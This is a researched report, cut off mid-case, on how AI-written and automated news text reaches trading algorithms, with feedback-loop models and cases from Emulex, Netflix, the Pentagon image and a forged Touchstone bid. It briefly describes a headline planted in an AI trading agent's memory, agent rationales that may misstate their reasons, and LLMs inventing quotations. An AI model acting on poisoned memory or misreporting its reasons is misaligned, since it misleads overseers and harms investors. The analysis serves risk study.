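# Feedback risks when machine-generated text feeds automated trading systems

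## How news text turns into automated trades

Automated trading systems use *trading algorithms*, programs that decide on or place orders for shares, bonds, currencies and other assets without a person approving each one. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) reports estimates that 60 to 70% of trades are algorithmic. Some algorithms use only prices. Others use news, some of which is now written by software, so one program's text can lead another to trade before a person has checked it.

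If the text is wrong, the price moves on a mistake. The problem is limited if the price returns to its earlier level once somebody notices the error. The larger worry is a *feedback loop*, in which the price move causes more trades, or more text for machines to read, and these push the price further in the same direction.

### From the source to the order

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), a large seller of market data, advertises its fastest news feed in a fact sheet called *Headlines Direct*. An example in it, a headline about the oil company Chevron, shows how news text reaches trading systems. Chevron posted its fourth-quarter results on its own website. At 09:47:27.087 the news agency Reuters began to pick them up and put out short alerts, including "CHEVRON CORP : QTRLY ADJ SHR $2.06", which means adjusted earnings of $2.06 per share for the quarter. Analysts had expected $2.11.

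A newswire such as Reuters, which sells news to publishers and financial firms, is often the last place where a person reads the text before automated systems trade on it. In an interview reproduced in *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025), Reuters speed editor Chris Peters told a colleague that an in-house AI tool called Fact Genie scans a whole press release in under five seconds and suggests alerts. A journalist checks them and decides whether to publish, and the first alert often goes out within six seconds. If the scan takes most of five seconds, the journalist has only a second or two, about enough to compare one number with one line of the release. Peters also said that structured data such as earnings lend themselves to automation, so the Chevron alert may not have had even that brief check. *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports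 that Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni told a conference that no text drafted by Fact Genie goes out until a person has looked at it. The British agency PA Media does not let AI generate wire copy at all.

Other suppliers publish AI-generated text that no person has checked. LSEG's *Public Technologies News Briefs* (2025) describes a service that uses generative AI to summarise company announcements. It produces nearly 2,500 items per business day on about 12,000 companies. Each item carries a code showing that AI generated it "without human review". Trading firms can choose whether to filter items by this code.

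The text can also come from social media users rather than companies. Nieman Lab's *Reuters built its own algorithmic prediction tool* (2016) describes a tool Reuters built to spot and verify breaking news on Twitter. Posts found this way can reach trading programs through the newswire, after an editor has handled them. A firm that feeds social posts directly into its own programs bypasses the newswire and its editors.

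The alert then goes to a data vendor, LSEG, which turns it into a compact binary message and releases it to all subscribers at once from a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey. Subscribers can connect their own machines there. LSEG also sells *news analytics*, software that turns a news item into data a program can trade on, such as scores for tone, novelty and relevance to a given company.

At the trading firm, a parser extracts the company (Chevron), the measure (adjusted quarterly earnings per share) and the value (2.06). A trading rule compares that value with a stored forecast. For example, a hypothetical rule sells 1,000 shares whenever earnings are more than 2% below forecast. Chevron missed by 2.4%, so the program sends a sell order to the exchange. For a headline with no number, the rule would use the scores instead, perhaps selling when relevance and novelty are high and the tone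 is strongly negative.

Nobody approves that particular order, but people chose the feed and wrote the rule. They can also cap the size of orders in advance, and someone on the trading desk can use a *kill switch*, which stops the system and cancels its open orders at once. None of these controls requires anyone to read the headline in time. EU law still treats such trading as algorithmic. The definition covers trading in which a computer determines things like the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) adds that a person stepping in during the process does not take the trading outside that definition.

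### What an order does to the price

An exchange keeps an *order book*, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. Here are the buy orders in an invented order book for a stock that trades near $100. The last column shows the same book after half of the buying interest at each price has gone.

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Shares wanted after cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | 150 |
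| $99.90 | 200 | 100 |
| $99.50 | 500 | 250 |
| $99.00 | 1,000 | 500 |
| $98.00 | 1,500 | 750 |

A program that sells 1,000 shares immediately, at whatever price it can get, uses up the first three rows of the full book. It receives $99.73 a share on average, and the best price left for the next seller is $99.00, a fall of 1%. That fall is the order's *price impact*, which is how far the order moves the price. *Liquidity* is how much people can trade without moving the price much. The thinner book has half the liquidity, so the same 1,000 shares use up four rows and leave a best price of $98.00, twice the fall.

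A program can react to a headline without trading, by withdrawing its quotes. LSEG warns in an advertisement that firms quoting prices in the options market can lose tens of thousands of dollars in under a millisecond if they fail to do this when a story breaks. Firms therefore withdraw their quotes, which leaves fewer orders to trade against just as sellers arrive. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) states that algorithms have improved liquidity in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

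After a trade empties a price level, new orders may refill it and restore the old price, or the price may move. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, looked at moments in May 2017 when the gap between the best buying and selling prices of eight liquid US stocks widened for less than a millisecond. Nearly all of these moments began with a trade that had used up a quote. In 17 to 58% of cases, depending on the stock, new orders refilled the level within the next millisecond and the old price returned. In 41 to 80%, the other side of the book followed and the price moved.

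### Three kinds of machine trader

The Chevron program is an example of the oldest kind of system that trades on text, which applies fixed rules or scores. Its logic is written down, and the same headline always produces the same order.

An *AI trading agent* is a system in which a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, reads news and market data and chooses trades. Some agents already manage real money (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual oversight suits these agents poorly. Nobody has written down an agent's logic, and the free-text rationale it produces may misstate why it acted. The agent also keeps its own memories and beliefs between sessions, and it may make different decisions from identical inputs.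 In one test the paper reviews, leading models repeated their decisions between 50 and 96% of the time.

Many trading programs read no text and trade on prices instead. Some sell when a price falls below a set level, some follow trends, and some buy in one market and sell in another when prices in the two diverge. A false headline can still trigger these programs by moving prices.

Some systems fall between fixed rules and agents. In *Track or Follow?*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) built one in which an LLM answers 13 set questions about each news item, such as whether it is new, whether it is about the firm, and whether it helps or harms the business. The LLM returns only probabilities. Rule-based code then sets the position, within a fixed limit on how far text can move it.

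### Why incidents rarely show which kind acted

If a price drops half a second after a false headline, machines may well have read the headline and sold, but the price record alone is not enough to establish that.

The timing of a sale gives some evidence of who or what made it. A sale within a few milliseconds of a headline was not a person's reaction, and probably not a hosted LLM's either. In the system that Feng and colleagues built, 95% of model requests came back within 1.84 seconds. But a program that read the headline and a program that saw the first program's sale can both act within the same few milliseconds. After several seconds, the sale could also have come from a person or an AI agent. An agent can also act days later, and anyone studying only the minutes after the headline would miss those orders. Ren and colleagues follow an invented case in which an altered headline, "NVDA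 upgraded", enters an agent's memory on day 1 and leads to purchases of Nvidia shares on days 3 and 5.

Prices also often jump without any news. *Stock price jumps* (2008) counted seven to eight jumps per stock per day and found that most had no news behind them, and that most news caused no jump. In *Riding Wavelets* (2024), only about 4.3% of jumps came within three minutes of a news item. That figure is probably too low, since news that doesn't name a stock, such as an announcement about oil prices, can still move it. Even so, a jump near a headline is weaker evidence than it seems that the headline caused the jump.

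Regulators can see more than the public, including order records that show who ordered what and when. If a program follows a fixed rule, the firm can also produce that rule. Ren and colleagues point out that order records don't show why an agent made a trade, and no study they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Oversight also has gaps between markets. According to *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, The DESK's account of the 2020 staff report, nobody had found a clear source for either of two earlier disruptions, and no regulator could see most US Treasury trading across both cash and futures.

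### When price moves cause more trades

In the simplest feedback loop, a headline causes a price to fall, programs that trade on price changes sell, and their selling lowers the price again. This loop can continue without any more text.

A toy model shows how much depends on the strength of the response. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real market. Let each 1% fall cause selling that lowers the price by a further *g*%. An initial fall of 1% then causes a second of *g*%, which causes a third of *g*²%, and so on. When *g* is below 1 the total is

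1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*) %.

| *g* | Fall after 5 rounds | Fall after 10 rounds | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | no limit |
| 1.2 | 7.4% | 26% | no limit |

At *g* = 0.5, the total fall is twice the initial fall, and nearly all of it happens within five rounds, counting the initial fall as the first. At 0.9, the total is ten times the initial fall, and raising *g* to 0.95 doubles the total to 20%. At 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the one before, and nothing in the model stops the fall.

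The value of *g* depends on the order book. If every 1% fall triggers the sale of 500 shares, those sales lower the best price in the full book above from $100.00 to $99.50, so *g* is 0.5. In the thinner book, they lower it to $99.00, so *g* is 1. The buyers' cancellations have kept the loop from dying out, with no change in the sellers' behaviour.

Real falls end because *g* does not stay constant. Some traders decide the stock is now cheap and buy it, and sellers run out of shares they want to sell. An exchange may halt trading, which gives both sides time to look at the news. If a false report caused the fall, a correction removes the reason to sell, but it does not directly affect programs that were only following the price.

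Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a model with the same arithmetic to futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US stocks. Each price change in the model triggers *n* further changes on average, so one outside event leads to an average of *n*/(1 − *n*) further changes in total. Their estimate of *n* rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, and reached 0.95 at the peak of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. It stayed in its normal range on 27 April 2010, when a cut to Greece's credit rating set off a similar fall on similar trading volume. These estimates are consistent with news driving the April fall and the May fall feeding on itself, but *n* counts price changes of any size or direction, so it does not measure *g*, though the two are related.

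The estimates are also in dispute. Filimonov and Sornette themselves later showed that the fitting procedure can produce high values on its own, and Lee regards the question as unsettled. In the combined price feed for US stocks, Lee found that about half of the recorded changes in some heavily traded shares are momentary states that resolve within a millisecond, which the model counts as one change triggering another. Fits to the raw data showed about three times as much triggering within one second as fits to cleaned data. (The futures trade on a single exchange, so that particular fault does not carry over to the 2012 figures.)

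### When price moves cause more text

Price moves are themselves news. Reuters' Lynx Insight tool searches market data for newsworthy facts and offers them to journalists, according to *New automated tool at Reuters helps its 'cybernetic newsrooms' find stories*. When the US business channel CNBC broadcast a false report about tariffs in April 2025, it explained that it had been "chasing the news of the market moves in real time", according to The Hill's *CNBC says it aired ‘unconfirmed’ report on Trump tariff plans*.

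Feng and colleagues measured how much of this material reaches programs that read news, using commercial newswire items about 100 heavily traded US companies. Of the items their system kept for testing, 7.1% reported the price move itself. The share was 19.0% for items from named outside contributors and 0.6% for items from the wire's own desk. A program that scores "shares tumble after results" as bad news and sells is, in effect, selling because the price fell. Of the earnings items that could be matched with a company's official filing, 72% appeared after the filing, with a median delay of 32 minutes.

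Feng and colleagues compared the LLM's scores with each stock's return around the event, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.341 for items that appeared to report the price move and 0.089 for the rest. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) uses another method and also finds that prices move before the news is published. Around earnings news, prices moved 1.41% in the direction of the news before publication and 0.42% on the day, then 0.05% the other way.

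News text is also used to generate more text. Ramachandran's *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* reports that AI-generated bullet points, which journalists edit, now accompany 94% of major Reuters stories, up from 33% before the tool existed. The same claim can therefore arrive as an alert, a story and a summary, and a poorly designed program will count it three times. Novelty scores are partly meant to prevent this, but they work less well when a rewrite adds the latest price fall, because the item then contains some new information.

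The first half of this loop, from price to text, is much better documented than the second, in which machines trade on that text and push the price further. When Feng and colleagues measured returns from the first trade after publication, the correlation fell to 0.023, which makes a strong further push unlikely in large US stocks on ordinary days. Shares of small companies with thin order books could behave quite differently, but the data do not cover them.

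### Errors, forgeries and misreadings

A trading program responds the same way to an honest mistake and a planted lie, but the difference matters when designing checks. A forger can study a check and write text that passes it, whereas a software fault that drops a minus sign will not change in response.

Text can also mislead without being false. Checking the company's own release would expose a false alert that Chevron had earned $1.06 a share. But if last year's figure arrived with today's timestamp, the text would still be true, a second source might well confirm it, and only the original date would show that it was old. A program could also misread accurate, current text by comparing a figure for adjusted earnings with a forecast for unadjusted earnings.

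People misread statements too, and spread their errors as text. In April 2025 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett gave a noncommittal answer to a question about pausing tariffs. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, traced how accounts on X turned his answer into a false headline that the president was considering a 90-day pause. The interview was real and recent, but a program that took in only the headline would have had no sign that Hassett had hedged.

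## Financial text written by machines: errors and forgeries

### Earnings stories from a template

In July 2014, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began using software to write stories about company earnings. Its reporters had been writing about 300 such stories a quarter, according to Colford's announcement to AP customers, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. AP expected the software to produce up to 4,400 a quarter.

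Zacks Investment Research, a data company, keeps a database of reported results and analysts' forecasts. When new results go in, software from a second company, Automated Insights, turns them into a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds. The story comes from a template, not a language model. The template is a set of fixed sentences with gaps for the figures, plus rules for choosing between wordings. Under a simplified rule, the software might print "topped" if earnings per share are above the average forecast and "missed" if below.

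AP still publishes these stories. The Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) gives the average forecast in the same sentence, except for its two numbers, that AP used for the snack maker Inventure Foods in November 2016. The story also follows its rules literally, stating that revenue "did not meet" forecasts because Netflix had $12.56 billion against a forecast of $12.57 billion. A reporter might well have called that 0.08% shortfall in line. News analytics that scores wording could count the sentence as bad news.

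At first, five reporters compared the automated stories with the companies' press releases before publication. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* reports that from October 2014 the stories went straight to AP's wire. Financial news was therefore being published without human review more than ten years before LSEG's AI summaries. An AP editor interviewed by White in *Automated earnings stories multiply* recalled "a fair number of errors" during testing, but said that mistakes had since become rare and nearly always came from wrongly entered numbers. The editor also said that reporters had made far more errors when they wrote the stories by hand. AP gave no figures for the errors in either the automated or the handwritten stories.

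### What the automated stories did to trading

Three accounting researchers, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, used AP's rollout of automated stories to study how news coverage affects a stock. This is usually hard to measure because journalists write about companies when something has happened, so traders may be reacting to the event instead of the article. The automated stories largely avoid that problem because AP expanded its coverage when software made it cheap to do so, and the stories contained only information that the companies had made public a few hours earlier.

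According to Simmons (2017), the study covered 2,433 smaller companies, with a median market value of $250 million, whose earnings AP had not previously reported. AP introduced automated coverage of these companies in stages from October 2014, and about two-thirds had it a year later. The researchers could therefore compare companies that already had coverage with those that did not yet have it.

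Once coverage began, trading in a company's shares in the two days around an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average. Liquidity improved, and prices did not become more volatile. The researchers found no evidence that prices adjusted to the earnings news any faster or slower than before.

This is good evidence that machine-written text can cause trades, even when it contains nothing new. But the extra traders were probably people. Blankespoor told Simmons that the researchers couldn't see who was reading the stories, and guessed that the readers were casual investors rather than professionals with a live news feed. A trading algorithm that used the earnings figures would have had them hours earlier. In the toy model of a feedback loop, more liquidity means a smaller *g*, so on this evidence accurate automated stories make a runaway fall slightly less likely. The study wasn't designed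 to measure the effect of false stories.

### Netflix's stock split

In July 2015, AP published an automated story with the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". Netflix had in fact beaten them.

The company had just split its stock seven for one. An investor who held one share worth about $700 on the Tuesday held seven shares worth about $98 each on the Wednesday, and the split did not change the total value of the holding. The AP story twice compared figures from before the split with figures from after it.

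The story compared Netflix's earnings of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents per old share. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* points out that other outlets correctly gave the forecast as 4 cents. The story also stated that Netflix shares had "decreased 71%" since January, a line that Business Insider's *Humans* picked out. A fall of 71% to $98 implies a January price of about $338. But each old share had become seven new ones, together worth $686, so an investor's holding had roughly doubled in value.

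Business Insider blamed the software, but Splinter said a reporter could have used the old forecast. AP's Lou Ferrara, who oversaw business news, told Splinter that he did not yet know where the error came from. Bad input data seems the most likely explanation, since two separate figures were wrong in the same way.

Netflix shares rose by more than 10% after the results. Neither account mentions a trading algorithm that acted on the AP story, and if any did sell, they did not stop the rise. A program could also have made the same mistake using Netflix's own release, by comparing the correct figure of 6 cents with a stored forecast that nobody had adjusted for the split. It would have calculated a miss of 81% and sold.

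### Fluent errors from language models

A template fails on unusual data that its designers did not plan for. If they overlooked stock splits, for example, every company that splits its stock can trigger the same error until somebody fixes the rule. A template with no slot for quotations cannot produce a false one, but an LLM can, because it generates plausible text without any requirement that each statement match a record.

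In a case from May 2025, Fincrime Central, a website about financial crime, attributed a made-up quotation to Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets. The site's writer, Kahn, told AML Intelligence (2025) that he usually wrote a short version of an article and asked AI "to make it longer". His source was the FCA's real work programme for the year, but when a writer asks for a longer article without supplying more material, the model has to make it up. Kahn first removed the quotation and then deleted the article. No trading algorithm is known to have acted on it.

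Summarising carries a similar risk. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such mistakes, that The New York Times presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The summary may have been fair, but he had not said those words. This matters for trading because much machine-read news now consists of summaries, and a program that treats a chief executive's exact words as stronger evidence than a paraphrase would give a false quotation too much weight.

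Cases like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because a list of mistakes leaves out the articles that were fine. Two other figures are sometimes mistaken for error rates. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through detection software and classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, which measures how much AI is used, not how accurate it is. The paper also cites a Pew Research survey in which 49% of Americans who get news from AI assistants said they had come across inaccurate information there. That figure counts people who noticed at least one error, so it could be high even if errors were rare.

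Volume makes even a low error rate important. If one in 1,000 of LSEG's unreviewed AI summaries contained a serious error, subscribers would receive two or three such errors every business day. (The rate is invented for illustration.)

### How much company news AI writes

Many earnings figures, mergers and product announcements first appear in press releases. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 537,413 corporate releases from January 2022 to September 2024. Their method estimates from word frequencies across a collection how much of the text an LLM wrote or substantially changed, but does not classify individual releases. On text from before ChatGPT's launch, it gave an estimate of 2 to 3%, which measures its false positives. By September 2024, the estimate had reached 23.8% for the distribution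 service Newswire and about 16% for the larger PR Newswire.

Growth seemed to have levelled off by then. Liang and colleagues suggested that this was because the companies willing to use AI were already using it, or because newer models wrote text that was harder to tell from human writing.

Newer figures suggest that growth has resumed. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports on 178,672 PR Newswire releases scanned by Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. The share containing some AI-generated text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. PR Newswire's own surveys also found increasing use of AI for press releases, from 57% of communications staff in 2025 (PR Newswire, *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases*) to 70% of 1,016 a year later (Everything-PR, *PR Newswire Press Release Report*, 2026).

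| Source | What the percentage counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Text on PR Newswire | September 2024 | about 16% |
| Aerts | PR Newswire releases with any AI text | August 2025 | 22% |
| Aerts | PR Newswire releases with any AI text | June 2026 | 48% |
| PR Newswire | Communications staff who use AI for releases | 2025 | 57% |
| Everything-PR | Communications staff who use AI for releases | 2026 | 70% |

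The first and third rows aren't directly comparable, because one measures the share of text and the other the share of releases. In the median release that Pangram flagged, AI had written 52% of the text. If the average is also about half, then AI wrote roughly a quarter of all the text on PR Newswire in June 2026, up from 16%. That is a much smaller increase than the apparent tripling between the two rows.

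The starting point is also disputed. Pangram rescanned the PR Newswire releases from the earlier study and concluded that Liang and colleagues had overestimated AI use. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* suggests that true use was probably higher than the study's estimate, because its method has trouble detecting AI text that a person has heavily edited. If Pangram is right, growth since 2024 has been faster than the table implies.

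Pangram has an interest in the reliability of its detector, and Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* notes that such tools remain divisive. However, a recent working paper found that the commercial ones had become far better. False alarms are unlikely to explain the result. The newspaper study cites an independent test in which Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human-written texts. At that rate, it would have flagged about 140 of the 178,672 releases by mistake, but it flagged 61,523. Press releases are more formulaic than most writing, so the true rate of false alarms may be higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to matter much.

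Much of this text is irrelevant to trading programs. One marketing company, HelloNation, issued 2,198 of the 15,205 releases that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, about one in seven. In banking and financial services, 25% of releases contained AI text and 7% were fully AI-generated. For financial technology companies, many of them tiny start-ups, the figures were 44% and 12%. The companies most likely to publish AI-written announcements may therefore also have the thinnest order books, where a false statement would move the price most.

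Analysts' research reports contained far less AI text, at least until recently. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) used the same detector on 32,516 reports from 2023 and 2024 and found AI-generated passages in 105 of them, or 0.3%. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) looked at reports prepared with the data platform FactSet and found weak statistical evidence that their style became somewhat more machine-like after FactSet added AI tools.

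None of these studies tested whether the AI-written releases were accurate. A company that drafts a release with an LLM and then checks every figure publishes the same facts as it would have without the LLM.

### Companies that write for machines

Companies also adjust their wording because they know software will read it. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang found this in American companies' regulatory filings. Where software downloaded a company's filings more often, the company made them easier for software to process and used fewer of the words that a well-known 2011 finance dictionary classes as negative.

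News analytics software that counts negative words will then give a better score to a company whose business has not improved. Every sentence in the filing may be true, so fact-checking it would not reveal the problem.

Companies are now advised to write for a newer group of machine readers. Strle writes in *PR Trends 2026* that AI bots from OpenAI and Microsoft account for more than half of the news activity on TMX Newsfile, a Canadian press release service. TMX Newsfile tells its customers to write for machines as well as people. In April 2026 a competitor, Notified (2026), launched a tool that suggests edits to help AI search engines understand a draft and cite it more often.

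These companies are selling services, and they are targeting chatbots and search engines rather than trading algorithms. But an AI trading agent could look up a company through a search tool, and it would then see first the releases best adapted to that tool, which may not be the most informative.

### The Pentagon image

In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and reached popular investing websites. Experts thought that AI had probably generated it. The S&P 500 fell by 0.3%, while gold and US government bonds rose, as Pladson recounts in *AI*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Markets were back to normal within a couple of hours.

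A fall as small as 0.3% can happen on an ordinary morning for no clear reason. But gold and bonds rose at the same time, which makes coincidence less likely, because investors tend to buy both when they fear an attack or a war.

Commentators disagreed about the role of trading algorithms in the fall. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a financial newsletter, blamed programs that turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. Nir Vulkan, an economist at Oxford, doubted that they were the main cause. He argued that very fast programs trade with relatively little money, and that the algorithms most hedge funds use hold positions for much longer and would not react to such a brief dip.

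Vulkan's argument does not rule fast programs out. They can lower a price without much money if other firms withdraw their quotes at the same moment. But Kobeissi was describing how such programs work in general, and did not point to any order that one of them placed that morning. People also had plenty of time to see the picture and sell. So the role of algorithms here is an assumption, though a reasonable one. If programs that read text did react, they probably reacted to posts and headlines about an explosion and not to the picture itself. (Researchers have since replayed the false report to AI trading agents in a simulated market.)

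### The forged bid for Touchstone

The Touchstone case is much better documented, because it ended in court. Between May and November 2024, Christopher Woolcott, a Londoner with personal debts, bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company whose shares trade in Toronto and on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. He then made up a buyer for the company.

Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports what the court heard. Woolcott wrote to Touchstone as "Simon Jones" of a private equity firm and offered £154 million for the company, about twice its market value. He enclosed a forged HSBC letter stating that the buyer had £217 million in an account, and another from a fictitious solicitor at a real law firm. He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance". The logos came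 from Google, and he made up the signatures.

Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash offer at nearly double the share price was too good to be true, but he met the supposed bidder's representative at a London hotel. The representative was Woolcott again, using another name and a Boston accent, and he pressed for the board to announce the bid publicly. Woolcott also joined an online discussion group for Touchstone investors, where he planned to leak the news.

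The FCA opened a criminal investigation in March 2025 and traced three phone numbers used by the invented characters to a single handset. Woolcott pleaded guilty on 10 September 2026 to one count of fraud and three of making a false instrument, according to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*. On 10 November he received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years (FCA, *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company*, 2026). He must also do 200 hours of community service and pay costs of about £4,600, according to Colliander's *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (2026).

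The accounts contain no report of a response in the share price. The FCA stated that Woolcott would have gained from a rise "had the fake takeover bid been announced to the market", which implies it never was. If so, trading algorithms had no public text to read, and none is known to have acted on the forgery.

If the board had believed him, Touchstone itself would have announced the offer through its usual channels. A program that checked only the text's source would have accepted the announcement and would probably have bought shares. ChatGPT made the forged documents easier to produce, but the forgery failed before any announcement because an executive who knew what his company was worth found the offered price implausible.

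### A penalty in China

The Chinese case involved a published article but no reported trade. On 20 May 2026 a man in Sichuan province, whom the authorities identified only by the surname Wang, posted an AI-written article of about 3,000 characters on the outlook for Chinese shares. Xinhua's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* ("Internet user punished for using AI to fabricate stock market rumours", 2026) reports that the article contained false claims about a tax on share trading and a rule that would let investors buy and sell a share on the same day. The article also misrepresented policy on quantitative trading, which is trading based on mathematical models.

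Local police imposed an administrative penalty, and the article was taken down. Xinhua's report in June described the article as disruptive to the market but gave no figure for any price move and did not mention trading algorithms acting on the text.

According to the police, Wang wanted advertising revenue from the traffic. That makes this kind of fabrication harder to catch than Woolcott's. Woolcott had to buy shares to profit from his forgery, and the FCA traced him through records of share transactions. A writer who earns money from clicks leaves no such records and profits whether or not the market moves.

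## False stories about single companies: Emulex, United Airlines and Lyft

Unlike Woolcott's forged bid for Touchstone, a forged press release about Emulex, a Californian maker of parts for data-storage networks, reached the market in August 2000. The company lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. An outdated article did similar damage to United Airlines in 2008, and in 2024 a typing error helped push shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft up by as much as 67%.

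### Emulex, August 2000

The forger, Mark Jakob, was 23 and had just left a job at Internet Wire, a company that distributed press releases. On 17 and 18 August he sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at an average of $80, according to a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2000). Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. But the price rose to over $113 by 24 August, leaving Jakob more than $97,000 down.

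That evening he emailed Internet Wire from a computer at a community college, posing as a public relations executive acting for Emulex, and asked for a release to go out when the market opened at 9:30 the next morning. The release said that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate a profit as a loss. It carried Emulex's logo and a real contact name and telephone number, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000). Internet Wire had few staff at night. Its chief executive said the forger had convinced its staff that all the necessary checks were complete, according to Sutel's *Internet Wire Increasing Security Following Hoax* (2000).

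Bloomberg and other news services automatically rebroadcast the release at about 9:30, according to Judge Pollack's ruling in a later lawsuit by Emulex investors, *Hart v. Internet Wire, Inc* (2001). The prices below come from the SEC, CNNfn and a business-school case study published by Page (2023), an association of communications executives.

| New York time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
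| Previous day | Market closes | $113.06 |
| 9:30 | Internet Wire issues the release | |
| 10:13 | Bloomberg publishes its own headline on the resignation and the investigation | $103.94 |
| 10:14 | Bloomberg publishes a second headline, on the restated results | |
| 10:20 | | $75 |
| 10:26 | | $50 |
| 10:29 | Nasdaq, the exchange, halts trading | $43 |
| 10:57 | Bloomberg reports the hoax | |
| Afternoon | Trading resumes | up to $130 |
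| 16:00 | Market closes | $105.75 |

In the first 43 minutes the price fell by 8%. In the next 16 it fell by 59%, on 2.3 million shares. The claims were the same before and after 10:13, but now they came as a Bloomberg headline. A program that read press releases directly could have sold at 9:30, so the slow start suggests that such programs played little part, and none of these accounts mentions one. (When Wang and Saxena gave the same release to three LLMs acting as traders, all three sold their whole position.)

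The earlier fall in the stock also contributed to the headline. Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, Matthew Winkler, said afterwards that he was disappointed with how his organisation had handled the episode, but that it had been right to report the release, especially since the stock was already dropping. The release had probably caused at least some of that drop. Emulex is therefore an early example of the loop from price to text and back to price, though an editor rather than a program responded to the price.

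The stock kept falling until somebody at Emulex noticed. The release had gone out at 6:30 a.m. in California, and Bloomberg called the company once but got no answer. The chief executive, Paul Folino, whose resignation the release had falsely announced, got to his office an hour after it went out and called Nasdaq, which halted trading. Nasdaq's rules let it halt a single stock in extraordinary conditions, but the case study that Page published found no sign that anybody had tried to do so earlier.

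Trades made before the halt stood. A Nasdaq spokesman told CNNfn that SEC rules did not allow the exchange to cancel them. Emulex regained most of the lost $2.2 billion the same day, but people who had sold near the bottom did not get their shares back. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million, while Judge Pollack's opinion gives "$1.10 million". Spread over 2.3 million shares, that is a loss of about $48 a share by the first figure and 48 cents by the second. The stock had fallen $61, so the opinion almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point.

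Jakob bought back his 3,000 shares just before the halt, at a profit of over $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 more, which he sold the following Monday at a further profit of $186,000. He made more than three times as much from the recovery as from the fall, so exposing the hoax quickly did not deprive him of his profit. The authorities later took it from him. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records a 44-month prison sentence, an order to hand over about $353,000 and a penalty of $102,642. Judge Pollack dismissed the investors' suit against Internet Wire and Bloomberg because US securities fraud requires intent to deceive, and both companies had believed the release.

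### United Airlines, September 2008

The false news about United was true when it was first published. On 10 December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that United's parent company, UAL, had filed for bankruptcy. The article stayed in the online archive of the newspaper's owner, Tribune Company, after United left bankruptcy in 2006.

Somebody opened the old article on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Tribune newspaper in Florida, at 1:00:34 a.m. New York time on Sunday 7 September 2008, according to Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008). In Tribune's view, this single visit put the article on an automatically generated list of the most viewed stories because so few people were reading the business pages at that hour.

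Google's crawler, a program that visits websites and follows new links, found no link to the article when it checked the business section at 1:17:35. It found one at 1:36:38 and copied the article 19 seconds later, according to Google's account in *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008). The article's text had no date, but the top of the page showed "September 7, 2008", so Google News indexed the article as new. The first reader arrived from there three minutes later. Traffic grew during Sunday, and most of it came from Google. Those visits presumably also counted towards the newspaper's most-viewed list.

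On Monday morning, a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a Florida newsletter that covers troubled companies, searched Google for "bankruptcy 2008", and the United article came up first, according to McClatchy Newspapers' *How an online time warp blindsided United Airlines* (2008). The reporter presumably included the year to keep old stories out. The reporter wrote a short summary and posted it to Bloomberg, which distributes the newsletter's items on its terminals.

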